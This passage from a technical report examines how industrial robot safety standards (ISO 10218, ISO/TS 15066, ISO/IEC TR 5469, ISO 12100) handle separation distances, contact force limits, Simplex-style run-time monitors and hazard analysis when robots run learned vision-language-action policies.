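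The distance also affects output. A large field lets the robot move fast, but people just walking past keep stopping it. Shrinking the field reduces these stops, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder, and a large arm with a heavy load may not be able to brake that hard. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) looked for the best compromise in two working factory cells. A camera recorded where people went over several shifts, and software replayed their paths against different field sizes to count the stops each would have caused.

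In one cell, Bajrami and colleagues found that the field could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, about 17 percent. With the braking in the worked example, such a cut would lower the permitted speed from about 1.7 to 1.4 m/s, which raises output only if it prevents enough stops. Output across the two cells rose by an average of 9 percent. The camera had no control over the robot, so an error could produce a poor recommendation but couldn't disable the scanner, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposal. Two cells are too few to show what other factories would gain, and the researchers couldn't persuade any other company to try the system. The participating firms were also reluctant to change a layout that had already passed its safety checks, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

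In one survey, 75 percent of German system integrators said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. A simulation suggests that this complaint is justified when people are often near the robot. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used recorded human movements and had a simulated arm repeat a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds. An arm that slowed and stopped according to the separation formula finished 41 cycles, about one every six minutes, while an arm whose controller included the distance in its motion planning finished 789. With their settings, the first arm had to stand still whenever an approaching person was within 0.49 metres, and could reach 1 m/s only when the person was more than 1.48 metres away. In a cell that people rarely enter, the same rule would reduce the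 arm's output very little.

### Brief contact and clamping

Keeping a worker and a robot apart may be impractical when the worker has to reach into the robot's workspace all day. Power and force limiting allows contact, and the standards set different limits for two kinds. Contact is transient if the body part can move away, as when a robot arm bumps somebody's shoulder. Pressing a hand against a table is quasi-static contact, or clamping, because the hand cannot move away. The limits for clamping are lower because the person may stay trapped until the robot releases them.

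ISO/TS 15066 divides the body into 29 areas and sets contact limits for each. Malm lists examples and explains that the limits for brief contact are twice as high as those for clamping, which apply after half a second.

| Body area | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Brief contact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 120 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 180 | 360 |
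| Shoulder joint | 160 | 210 | 420 |
| Palm | 260 | 140 | 280 |
| Kneecap | 220 | 220 | 440 |

A clamping force of 140 newtons is about the weight of a 14-kilogram bag. Contact has to stay below both a force limit and a pressure limit, and the contact area determines which is reached first. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurers' association, describes the two limits as a single curve. The permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area, with the pressure limit as the slope, until it reaches the force limit. For the palm, this happens at about half a square centimetre, so the force limit is the main constraint on a padded forearm, while the corner of a gripper is more likely to exceed the pressure limit.

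Designers can often prevent clamping by leaving enough space between the robot and fixed objects. The minimum gaps in Malm's guide are 500 millimetres for the body, 120 for an arm, 100 for a hand and 25 for a finger. If every gap meets these minimums, designers mostly need to consider brief impacts, although the head still requires separate attention.

### Why a heavier load means a lower speed

ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a mass on a spring. When the robot hits a person, the two end up moving together, and the energy lost from their relative motion compresses the body's tissue. That energy is ½μv², where v is their relative speed at impact and μ is the reduced mass, mᵣmₕ/(mᵣ + mₕ), for a robot of effective mass mᵣ and a body part of mass mₕ. A spring of stiffness k compressed to the force limit F has absorbed F²/2k. Setting the two energies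 equal gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(μk).

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The limit for a brief impact is twice the clamping limit, or 280 newtons. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains that the specification lets designers estimate a robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. Combined with the chest's 40 kilograms, this gives a reduced mass of 8 kilograms and a permitted speed of 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s.

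If the arm also holds a 20-kilogram load, which is more than most arms of its weight can lift, its effective mass rises to 30 kilograms. The reduced mass is then about 17 kilograms, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.43 m/s. A movement that is acceptable with an empty gripper can therefore be too fast with a full one. A designer who doesn't know what the robot will pick up has to assume the heaviest load it can carry.

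Clamping lowers the permitted speed much further. A trapped chest can't move away, so all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into compressing it. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed is about 0.28 m/s for the empty arm and 0.16 m/s for the loaded one. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins* gives similarly low speeds for the back of the hand, at 0.26 m/s for a UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a KUKA iiwa, two common collaborative arms. Those speeds correspond to a hand that can't move away. For a free hand weighing 0.6 kilograms, the same formula would permit about 1.3 m/s, because even a heavy arm easily pushes the hand aside.

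Some researchers think the formula is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls it "severely conservative". Robot and person usually separate to some extent after an impact, whereas the formula assumes they move together. An arm's effective mass also depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, which a single fixed value doesn't reflect. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of the contact limits, found that using the fixed value generally gives lower speed limits than accounting for posture and direction. Assuming that a person could be trapped at any moment lowers the limits further.

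Even without these safety margins, contact-based protection would suit slow work best. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often remain better for fast applications. A robot behind a fence can move at full speed, and one with separation monitoring can do so while nobody is near, but one that relies on gentle contact must stay slow whenever somebody might touch it. Some cells combine the methods, running the robot fast when nobody is near and slowing it to a permitted contact speed when someone approaches.

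### The evidence behind the limits

The pressure limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study, whose 2014 final report ISO lists in the specification's bibliography. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. The limits are meant to keep contact near the onset of pain and well short of serious injury.

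A Korean experiment supports that reading. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, slowly pressed probes against the same 29 areas on 40 men. The men began to feel pain below the ISO limits and reached the most they could bear above them. Han and colleagues had hoped to find less restrictive limits that would let robots work faster, but their results show that the ISO limits are too strict only if one thinks workers should have to put up with more pain. The participants were also healthy, rested men in their twenties who knew the pain was coming, and an older worker hit by surprise may react differently.

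The limits for brief impacts have had less support. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that most earlier studies tested only pinching or clamping, and that researchers typically put the pain threshold for impacts at about twice the clamping value. Its own trial included impacts, but at only two places on the body. A presentation by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says that some of the ISO/TS 15066 values came from tests on volunteers and others from literature, without such tests to verify them. Doubts about the evidence go back to when the specification was still a draft, when HSE's *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a study for Britain's workplace safety regulator, examined the basis for the force limits.

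Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has since produced better data. It tested over 100 people between 2015 and 2019, using a pendulum for impacts and a probe for pinching, and calculated limits for both kinds of contact in all 29 areas. ISO said in 2016 that it expected its values to evolve, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition kept them. It's hard to see why such a long revision didn't update them. For now, the method's treatment of impact mechanics is probably too conservative, and its estimates of how much an impact will hurt are probably less certain than they look. These two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

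The new edition does require companies to measure the forces and pressures of contact, which checks the calculation. But Malm warns that a small change in where the robot strikes can greatly change the result, and Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators must rely on experience to choose which points to test.

### Heads, children and sharp tools

The head is the main exception to the rules that let a robot touch a person. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should prevent contact with the skull, face, eyes, ears and throat whenever reasonably practicable. Malm calculates that a 33.5-kilogram arm carrying 10 kilograms would reach the 65-newton limit for the face at 0.12 m/s, and adds that any speed is dangerous to the eyes. Even an arm kept low enough to touch a standing worker's hip may strike a crouching worker's face. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires a specific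 assessment of contact with the face and head. Depending on the result, a designer might restrict the arm's space, require eye protection or return to separation monitoring.

These calculations don't cover children. The volunteers in the pain studies were adults, and ISO wrote ISO 10218 for workplaces closed to the public. Using the contact formula for a child could give a dangerously high speed limit, because a lighter body moves away more easily and the formula therefore permits a higher speed. With a body mass of 10 kilograms instead of the adult's 40, the permitted speed of the empty arm in the chest example rises from 0.63 to 0.79 m/s. A child would also need lower force limits, which the standard doesn't provide, and an arm at the height of an adult's waist may be level with a child's head.

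The pressure limit makes it almost impossible to permit contact with sharp tools. A tip with an area of one square millimetre reaches the clamping limit for the palm at 2.6 newtons, about the weight of a large apple. In Malm's design process, the designer first checks whether the robot could hit someone's head or could cut, puncture, crush or burn them. If it could, limiting the force isn't enough, and the designer has to add external safeguarding such as a fence, a light curtain or separation monitoring. A collaborative arm may therefore need the same separation as an ordinary industrial robot while it holds a screwdriver.

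## Why might the same protections work for a robot whose behaviour is learned?

The formula for the protective separation distance has no term for the robot's task. If the owner of the palletising cell replaced the taught program with a learned policy, the scanner would monitor the same field, and a break in its signal would still stop the arm. A worker who walked in to pick up a dropped box would be as well protected as before, provided the arm still stopped as quickly.

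The central argument for using the established protections around learned robots is that a monitor that measures distance and speed can protect people from a policy nobody understands. The monitor doesn't have to predict what the policy will do, only make sure that the robot can still stop in time. Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, points out in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that being clever on average doesn't make a machine safe in the worst case. Designers design protective stops for the worst case, while training mostly improves average performance.

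Researchers have turned the argument into a proof. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) presents a "safety shield" that stops an arm before it can hit anyone, whatever action the policy chooses. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Before each short movement, software calculates that movement followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. It also calculates everywhere a nearby person's body could be during that time, assuming, for example, that each part moves at no more than 1.6 m/s. If the robot and the person can't come into contact, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified braking manoeuvre available.

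The proof requires no information about the policy, but it does require a measurement of the person's position with known limits on error and delay. It also fails if the person moves faster than assumed or the arm brakes more slowly than calculated.

### Five conditions

Outside a proof, the argument depends on five conditions:

1. The robot's speed, reach and stopping distance stay within known limits, whatever the policy commands.
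2. The hazard analysis has found the dangers that matter.
3. Those dangers come from the robot's moving body.
4. The safety function detects people reliably.
5. Stopping leaves everyone safe.

The taught palletiser comes close to meeting all five. Its arm is bolted to the floor and lifts one kind of box, the engineer has read its program, and a stopped arm rarely hurts anyone. A learned robot that fetches goods around an open warehouse could fail any of them. For example, if it hands a worker a leaking bottle of solvent, a scanner would not detect the danger and stop the robot.

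The conditions also assume that the policy cannot switch off the protections. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that parts of the robot's task software may fail but cannot bypass the safety mechanism. In a factory cell, separate wiring and a separate safety controller largely ensure this, but it is harder to ensure if the policy and the safety functions share a computer.

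### Limits on speed, reach and stopping distance

The first condition is easiest to meet with a fixed arm, because its links have fixed lengths and its motors have limited torque. Safety functions impose tighter limits by measuring the movement itself, so they work the same way whether a typing error or a neural network caused an excessive speed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports that some collaborative arms make a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, when a movement exceeds a safety-related limit. On the UR10e, only such a violation or a detected fault triggers this stop.

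Engineers would normally keep such stops rare by setting an ordinary speed limiter below the safety limit. The limiter doesn't need a performance level, because the safety function covers the cases it misses.

Relying on limits takes up more floor space. An engineer can at least look up how fast a taught program is supposed to move the arm near an opening, but with a learned policy, the designer of a fixed field has to assume that the arm may swing towards the person at the highest speed its safety functions allow. Suppose the arm in the earlier distance example usually moves at 0.5 m/s but has a limit of 1 m/s. The field then has to extend 1.05 metres, although about 0.65 metres would be enough for the usual speed. Lowering the limit allows a smaller field but slows every movement.

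Unplanned loads are a more serious problem, because an arm carrying a heavier load takes longer to stop. Suppose the same arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms when empty and stops from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds. If it picks up a 10-kilogram load and brakes with the same force, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop. The braking distance doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 metres, and the person walks another 0.48 metres in the extra time. The required separation grows from 1.05 to 1.68 metres, so a field sized for the empty gripper would be 63 centimetres too short.

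As with the contact limits, designers usually assume the arm is carrying the heaviest load it is rated for. That works on a line of identical boxes, but somebody may ask a learned robot to fetch a crate that nobody has weighed, and the arm may be strong enough to lift more than its rating. One remedy is a gripper that can't hold more than the rated load, although the designer must then consider where a dropped crate might land. Another is for the robot to lift slowly, estimate the weight from the effort in its joints and stop if the load is too heavy. If the stopping distance depends on that estimate, the estimate is part of the safety function and must meet the performance level required of that function.

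Long objects extend the arm's reach. An arm with a reach of 1.3 metres that grips a one-metre pipe by the end can hit somebody 2.3 metres from its base. If the outstretched arm swings around its base with the gripper moving at 1 m/s, the far end of the pipe moves at about 1.8 m/s. A safety function that monitors only the gripper's speed would not detect the pipe's higher speed. An integrator who knows about the pipe can enter its length in the safety settings, but a robot that chooses its own tools may pick up something longer.

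Speed limits alone don't guarantee gentle contact. Thumm and colleagues criticise a provision in the final draft of ISO 10218-2 that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the contact limits even at that speed.

A mobile base adds its own speed to the arm's. If the base drives at 1.5 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 1 m/s, the gripper approaches a person at 2.5 m/s. The base can also take the arm anywhere on the floor, so the protective field has to travel with the robot.

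Braking then depends on the floor. If the tyres' grip limits the braking, a base travelling at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. At 1.5 m/s, that is 0.19 metres with a coefficient of 0.6, plausible for dry concrete, and 0.57 metres with 0.2, plausible for an oily floor. The longer stop also gives the person time to walk another 0.82 metres towards the robot, so the robot needs about 1.2 metres more separation on the oily floor. Tsai and colleagues list unexpectedly low floor friction among the conditions a household robot should handle, and warn that a fallback may not work with the robot's current load and surroundings. Warehouse operators can control some of this by cleaning floors and restricting where the robot drives, but households can't be expected to do the same.

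For legged robots, the limits are still uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports 12 trials in which researchers cut the communication between a humanoid and its external safety controller in four ways. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A person walks about 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. The researchers have not yet measured how stopping distance varies with speed. They also have no overall failure rate for the stop, because the humanoid has no equivalent of the monitored switches that cut the power at the end of a conventional robot's chain of safety components.

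The first condition therefore holds well for a fixed arm with a known range of loads. For a wheeled robot, it holds if the owner also controls the floor and the designer allows for the added speed. Humanoid makers still have to show that it holds for their machines.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers were pairing untrusted controllers with trusted ones long before vision-language-action models. The best-known design is Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to let engineers safely test new, complex controllers on critical systems and update control software while a system was running.

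Simplex has a complex controller that does the job well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to certify only the simple controller and the monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The Simplex design works the same way whether the complex controller is a neural network or a human pilot.

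A robot with a protective stop follows the same pattern, with braking as its simple controller. The monitor has to switch to braking while braking can still prevent harm, and for an arm, the protective separation distance determines when it must switch. A fixed arm is an unusually favourable case because it can stand still, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original Simplex never returned control to the complex controller. Its own version does, as does the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), once the system is safe and stable. An industrial robot must also be able to resume after a protective stop to be useful, but what it does next is less predictable if it runs a learned policy. A taught program continues from a stored step, while a policy takes in new images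 and may choose a different movement or repeat the one that led to the stop.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the simple controller in advance by checking its commands while the system runs. In a case study with simulated groups of F-16s, the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though their neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also builds its run-time protection on Simplex, partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still not feasible.

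Similar designs appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. One is a back-up without AI, which may simply switch off the power. Another is a supervision function, sometimes called a safety cage, which keeps the AI's output within safe limits. For example, it might cap the speed command at 0.25 m/s whenever a person is within two metres, whatever speed the policy outputs.

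The technical report identifies two problems with such caps. First, if the limits are too tight, the limiter mostly determines how the robot behaves, and the owner gains little from the learned policy. Second, an arm moving at 1 m/s has momentum and doesn't slow down the instant the cap falls, so a limit on commands may act too late. The supervision function needs to account for the arm's actual movement and intervene while the arm can still stay within safe limits. Some safety filters use the same mathematics to correct a policy's commands instead of stopping the robot.

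A third option is to run several AI models and combine their outputs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents a draft in which designers would use this option only if they had neither a back-up nor workable limits. The published version of the draft lists the three options as alternatives that designers can also combine. The draft's order seems better for robots that can stop safely, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake at the same time.

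### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies a learned policy

The technical report's scope expressly includes conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. To help designers decide what evidence they need, it offers an example of a classification with two parts: how the system uses the AI, and how well existing methods can assure it. The first part has these usage levels:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
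|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can make automated decisions with it |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
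| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

The second part has three technology classes. In class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards aren't enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. In class III, no known methods can fill it. According to the technical report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into classes II and III.

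A neural network that detects people and triggers the stop is at level A1. One example in the technical report is a warehouse vehicle whose network turns camera images into distances for its protective stop. The vehicle's navigation software is isolated from the safety functions in a separate domain. A learned policy that only chooses movements also belongs outside the safety function, at level C or D.

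At level D, designers can use AI of any class, even AI that keeps learning after installation, and apply the ordinary principles of functional safety to the rest of the system. At level C, the AI is not allowed to keep learning after installation, and according to the technical report, no suitable set of methods is known for class III. So if a policy with billions of parameters is in class III, the whole approach depends on keeping it at level D.

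The technical report's example of level C is AI that increases or decreases the demand rate, which is how often a safety function has to act. A policy that chooses where an arm moves near people can easily do that, even if its software is completely isolated, so level D is hard to justify. A full fence helps, because its gate switch has to act when somebody opens the gate, wherever the arm is. In an open workspace, the designer could assume the highest demand rate that any behaviour of the robot could cause and show that the protections are still good enough. This would make a reasonable case for level D, but the technical report doesn't describe this approach, and it gives guidance rather than requirements.

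### Why the policy still matters

Even when a monitor works independently of the policy, the number of accidents depends on both, because the policy affects how often the monitor has to act. Suppose a protective stop fails to protect somebody, on average, once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If it is needed once per working day, with 250 working days a year, it fails 0.025 times a year, or once every 40 years. If it is needed 50 times a day, the same stop fails 1.25 times a year.

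These numbers are illustrative, and not every failure would injure someone. They also apply only to failures that can occur afresh at each demand, such as when a person runs faster than the designer assumed or reaches over a scanner's beam. Broken electronics are different because once a fault has disabled the stop, the next demand is dangerous whenever it comes. A PL d function averages fewer than 0.002 dangerous failures in a working year of 2,000 hours. If every fault is found at the next demand and repaired, additional demands can't raise the number of such failures above that.

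A policy can raise the demand rate by moving towards people, for example because its training data came from laboratories where nobody was walking past. It can also raise it by doing its task badly, since each dropped box or jammed part brings a worker into the robot's workspace. Clearing jams was already a common activity in the deaths Layne examined.

A policy that keeps its distance from people and rarely needs help might instead reduce demands on the safety function from 50 a day to five, and expected failures from 1.25 a year to 0.125. Good training is therefore useful, even if designers can't rely on it as a safety function.

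### Learned robots on a motor production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account of robots with learned behaviour on a working production line. The researchers work for Neuromeka, a robot company that makes electric motors at a factory in Pohang, South Korea. The task was to insert three flexible cables into a circuit board on each motor and solder them, with a clearance of only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres around each cable. Workers had previously done this by hand because the cables bend and the holes vary slightly in position.

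The system used two arms, one with a gripper and one with a soldering iron. A conventional program controlled the sequence, and taught movements handled the predictable steps. Neural networks controlled gripping the motor, inserting the cables and positioning the soldering iron, with less than 20 minutes of training data for each task. π0.5, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on the same data, succeeded less often at inserting cables.

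In 5 hours and 10 minutes of operation, the robots made 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations. Each motor took an average of 159 seconds, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers. In both failures, a network classified a cable as fully inserted while it was still vibrating, and the program moved on too early.

The workstation had no fence. A laser sensor at its corner scanned the area in three dimensions, and a neural network estimated ten times a second where people or other obstacles were. The arms stopped if the network detected something in the active workspace, and slowed to 70 percent of normal speed if it detected something only in a surrounding zone that extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. They also stopped if they detected a collision. A conventional low-level controller enforced the speed limits.

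This arrangement tests only part of the central argument. The speed limits didn't depend on the networks that performed the task, but the system relied on another neural network to detect people. Kim and colleagues describe their monitor as a research prototype and say certification would require more rigorous validation.

They used it to reduce delays in production. They recorded the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replayed the data under different safety rules. Their monitor added an estimated 9 percent to production time, compared with 23 percent for a conventional rule that stopped the arms whenever the sensor detected anything within 0.2 metres of the table.

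Kim and colleagues also calculated how hard the arms could hit someone at the reduced speed. The more energetic arm carried up to 0.295 joules, which is below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 joules) and the chest (1.6 joules) but above the limit for the face (0.11 joules). They considered a blow to the face unlikely because the ends of the arms stayed between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker's face could be at that height when they bend down to look at a motor. Slowing the arms to about 43 percent of normal speed would bring the energy within the face limit and require only a new setting in the low-level controller, with no retraining. However, the calculation assumes a blunt impact on a body part that can move away, so it doesn't account for the hot soldering iron that one of the arms holds.

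In the trial, an operator came to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes. At that rate, visits would place 32 to 40 demands on the monitor in an eight-hour day, not counting repairs. The trial itself would have included only about 20 to 25 visits, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten even if the monitor responded correctly every time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor fails in fewer than one of 10,000 demands, the company would need about 30,000 demands in a row without a failure, which would take three years at 40 a day.

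## Which steps of hazard analysis fail when behaviour cannot be listed in advance?

Neuromeka's engineers knew that their two robot arms would grip motors and insert and solder cables, so they could look for the hazards of those jobs. Every safety function depends on this kind of search, because designers choose and position a stop to deal with hazards they have already found. A robot that takes spoken requests may do jobs that nobody considered during the hazard analysis.

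Suppose a designer applies the analysis to both the palletiser and a very different robot, an arm on a fixed base beside a workbench in a repair shop. The arm runs a vision-language-action model, and a technician tells it to "clear the bench". The bench holds a half-repaired pump, some loose screws, a coffee mug, an open knife and a soldering iron that may still be hot. There is no fence because technicians work at the same bench.

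### The palletiser and the bench robot

Some limits are no harder to set for the bench robot than for the palletiser, because its arm has a fixed reach and a rated load, and the shop knows who works there. The limits of use are harder. The palletiser's designer can write "stacks sealed cartons of up to 15 kilograms", and most of the analysis follows from that. A similar limit for the bench robot, such as "moves objects of up to five kilograms from the bench to a shelf or a bin", would allow it to drop a hot soldering iron into a bin full of paper towels. ISO's 2025 draft of ISO 12100 gives the properties of the processed materials as an example of a limit, but the bench robot handles whatever people have left on the bench.

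ISO 10218 also relies on a known task, because it counts the task program as part of the robot application. ISO's robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2021) had already included a task program in the robot system. The palletiser's program is a file that fixes both the job and the movements. The bench robot has no single file that does both. Its neural network generates movements for whatever job the technician's sentence names. An integrator can examine the network in advance but not the sentence, because nobody has said it yet.

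The rules for sharing a workspace have a similar gap. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) quotes the definition of a collaborative task as a "portion of the robot sequence" when the robot and an operator are in the same safeguarded space. In a taught program, the integrator can mark that portion and lower the speed there. The bench robot has no written sequence to mark, so the integrator has to treat all of its work as collaborative, which is workable but slows the robot.

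The designer can still list tasks, because the ISO 12100 draft defines a task as something people do on or near the machine. Its minimum list has 15 entries, from setting and testing to clearing blockages and cleaning, and nearly all of them apply to both robots. But to identify the hazards in each task, the designer also has to know what the robot might be doing at the time. When a worker clears a jam at the palletiser, the designer knows that the arm was carrying a carton between the conveyor and the pallet. When a technician reaches across the bench for a screwdriver, the other robot's arm may be holding the mug or the knife, and nobody can say in advance which way it will be moving.

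Misuse is harder to identify. The latest draft, part of which appears in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), counts use as misuse only if it is "in a way not intended by the designer". Reaching through the palletiser's pallet opening clearly qualifies. The bench robot's intended use is so broad that it is hard to say what falls outside it. A technician who asks the robot to clear the bench while the iron is still hot may be misusing it or may be using it as intended.

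The definition also covers only what people do. If the request was reasonable and the robot put the hot iron in the bin, nobody misused anything. ISO's 2025 draft divides the machine's states into normal operation and malfunction. But no part of the robot failed, and it cleared the bench as the technician asked. A designer could record the event as a design deficiency, but doing so doesn't help anyone find the next one.

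The draft suggests using statistical data, accident history and comparison with other machines to estimate how often a hazardous event will occur. The palletiser's owner can look up failure rates for switches and count how often boxes jam. How often the bench robot swings a knife past somebody's arm depends on how often people leave knives out, how they word their requests and how the policy responds to each scene. Comparison is also less useful, because two arms of the same model can behave differently if their networks were trained differently.

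People also learn to keep clear of a machine that repeats the same movements. The draft lists practical experience with a machine among the things that help people avoid harm, but that experience helps less if the arm may take a different route each time.

A designer can avoid much of this problem by assuming the worst. Under the method in ISO 13849-1, the answers "serious", "often" and "hardly" lead to PL e, one grade above the palletiser's gate. The designer can therefore choose a performance level for a protective stop without knowing the missing frequencies. They matter more where no safety function applies. Without some idea of how often hot irons end up in the bin, for example, the designer can't tell whether a warning in the handbook is enough.

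The last step is to confirm that each remedy works. An engineer can measure a wider gap or test a scanner by walking into its field, whatever kind of robot is used. If the remedy for the soldering iron is to train the robot further, it is much harder to check.

### What ISO's guidance on machine learning covers

ISO/TR 22100-5, published in January 2021, explains in about six pages how to apply ISO 12100 to machines that use machine learning. It excludes learning systems designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and safety systems that contain AI, such as learned models that detect people.

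A machine can move unpredictably and still fall within that scope. In one of the technical report's examples, a laser cutting machine removes finished parts from sheet metal with over 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. If a part sticks, the machine tries another way of removing it, and what it learns is shared with other machines of the same type. Nobody could list those attempts in advance, but the technical report finds no additional hazard, because guards keep people away from the cutting table. It reaches the same conclusion for robots that work out how to load pieces of random sizes onto a pallet. By that reasoning, the fenced palletiser could run a learned policy and still be covered.

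The only example with safety implications is a driverless truck that chooses its own way through a plant where people work. The technical report compares it with a truck that follows set routes:

| Step | Truck on set routes | Truck that chooses its routes |
|---|---|---|
| Use limits | Known routes | Variable routes and speeds |
| Space limits | Known movements and known interaction with people | Variable movements within a set boundary, with unknown interaction with people inside it |
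| Time limits | Predictable wear, for example of the brakes | Only partly predictable wear |
| Hazard | Collision | Collision |
| Risk estimate | Based on speed, mass, load, braking and similar properties | The same, plus risks from higher speeds, sudden turns and areas with too little clearance |
| Protection | Guards | Sensors that slow, stop or reroute the truck, and a speed limit |

The method works for the truck, even though nobody knows where it will drive, because the only hazard in the comparison is a collision. The same reasoning would work for collisions with the bench robot's arm, by capping its speed, detecting people and stopping in time, but it doesn't help the designer with the hot iron.

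ISO/TR 22100-5 concludes that the ISO 12100 method can "completely" address the risks of AI if designers deal with them according to the use limits the manufacturer has specified. This leaves the manufacturer with the hardest part of the work, which is specifying those limits. It is debatable whether the bench robot meets this condition. Its maker could argue that an arm with a fixed reach and a capped speed acts within specified limits whatever anyone asks it to do. But reach and speed limit how the robot moves rather than what it is used for, and the buyer chose it because it will attempt almost any task.

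In July 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition of ISO/TR 22100-5 as the published one, so the current guidance is more than two years older than RT-2. The revision of ISO 12100 will absorb two other documents from the same series, but Certifico's preview shows that the latest draft still refers readers to ISO/TR 22100-5 as a separate document.

### Five problems with checking a trained remedy

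The integrator might try to solve the soldering iron problem by training the policy on extra recordings in which the arm leaves irons alone. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, describes five problems with verifying this kind of fix.

In conventional software, an engineer could write "do not grip anything hotter than 50°C" and trace that requirement to particular lines of code. Learned behaviour has no such specification, because the choice of training data largely replaces the written requirement. The training recordings might show an arm leaving several irons alone, but not why. If every iron was hot and had a cable and a blue handle, the policy may learn to avoid hot objects, objects with cables or objects with blue handles, because all three rules fit the recordings equally well.

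Trained remedies are also hard to separate from each other. Designers usually give each hazard its own remedy and keep the remedies from interfering, so they can test each one alone. For example, the palletiser's gate switch doesn't affect the width of the gap beside the fence. But the extra recordings alter the same network that controls everything else the bench robot does. The robot may now hesitate over glue guns, or hold knives differently. If the integrator later adds recordings about knives, somebody has to check the robot's behaviour with irons again.

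The third problem is limited test coverage. Testers of conventional software work from both the description of the problem and the structure of the program, which roughly correspond. If the palletiser must stop when its gripper loses vacuum, some part of the program handles that case, and an engineer can test it by pulling off a hose. A neural network has no such part, so testers can only try out situations, and there are far too many to try. If the bench holds eight of 30 possible kinds of object, there are 5,852,925 combinations. Testing each for one minute would take 11 years, even if position, lighting and wording never varied.

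Tests on real robots cover much less. *HazardArena* (2026), which examines how vision-language-action models respond to unsafe instructions, ran 100 trials with a real arm for each combination of model, training and instruction. Between trials, the researchers moved the objects by up to five centimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees. This design is reasonable for comparing models but weaker as a safety test, because even 100 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent. That limit would also apply only to scenes like those in the trials. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with the models' capabilities.

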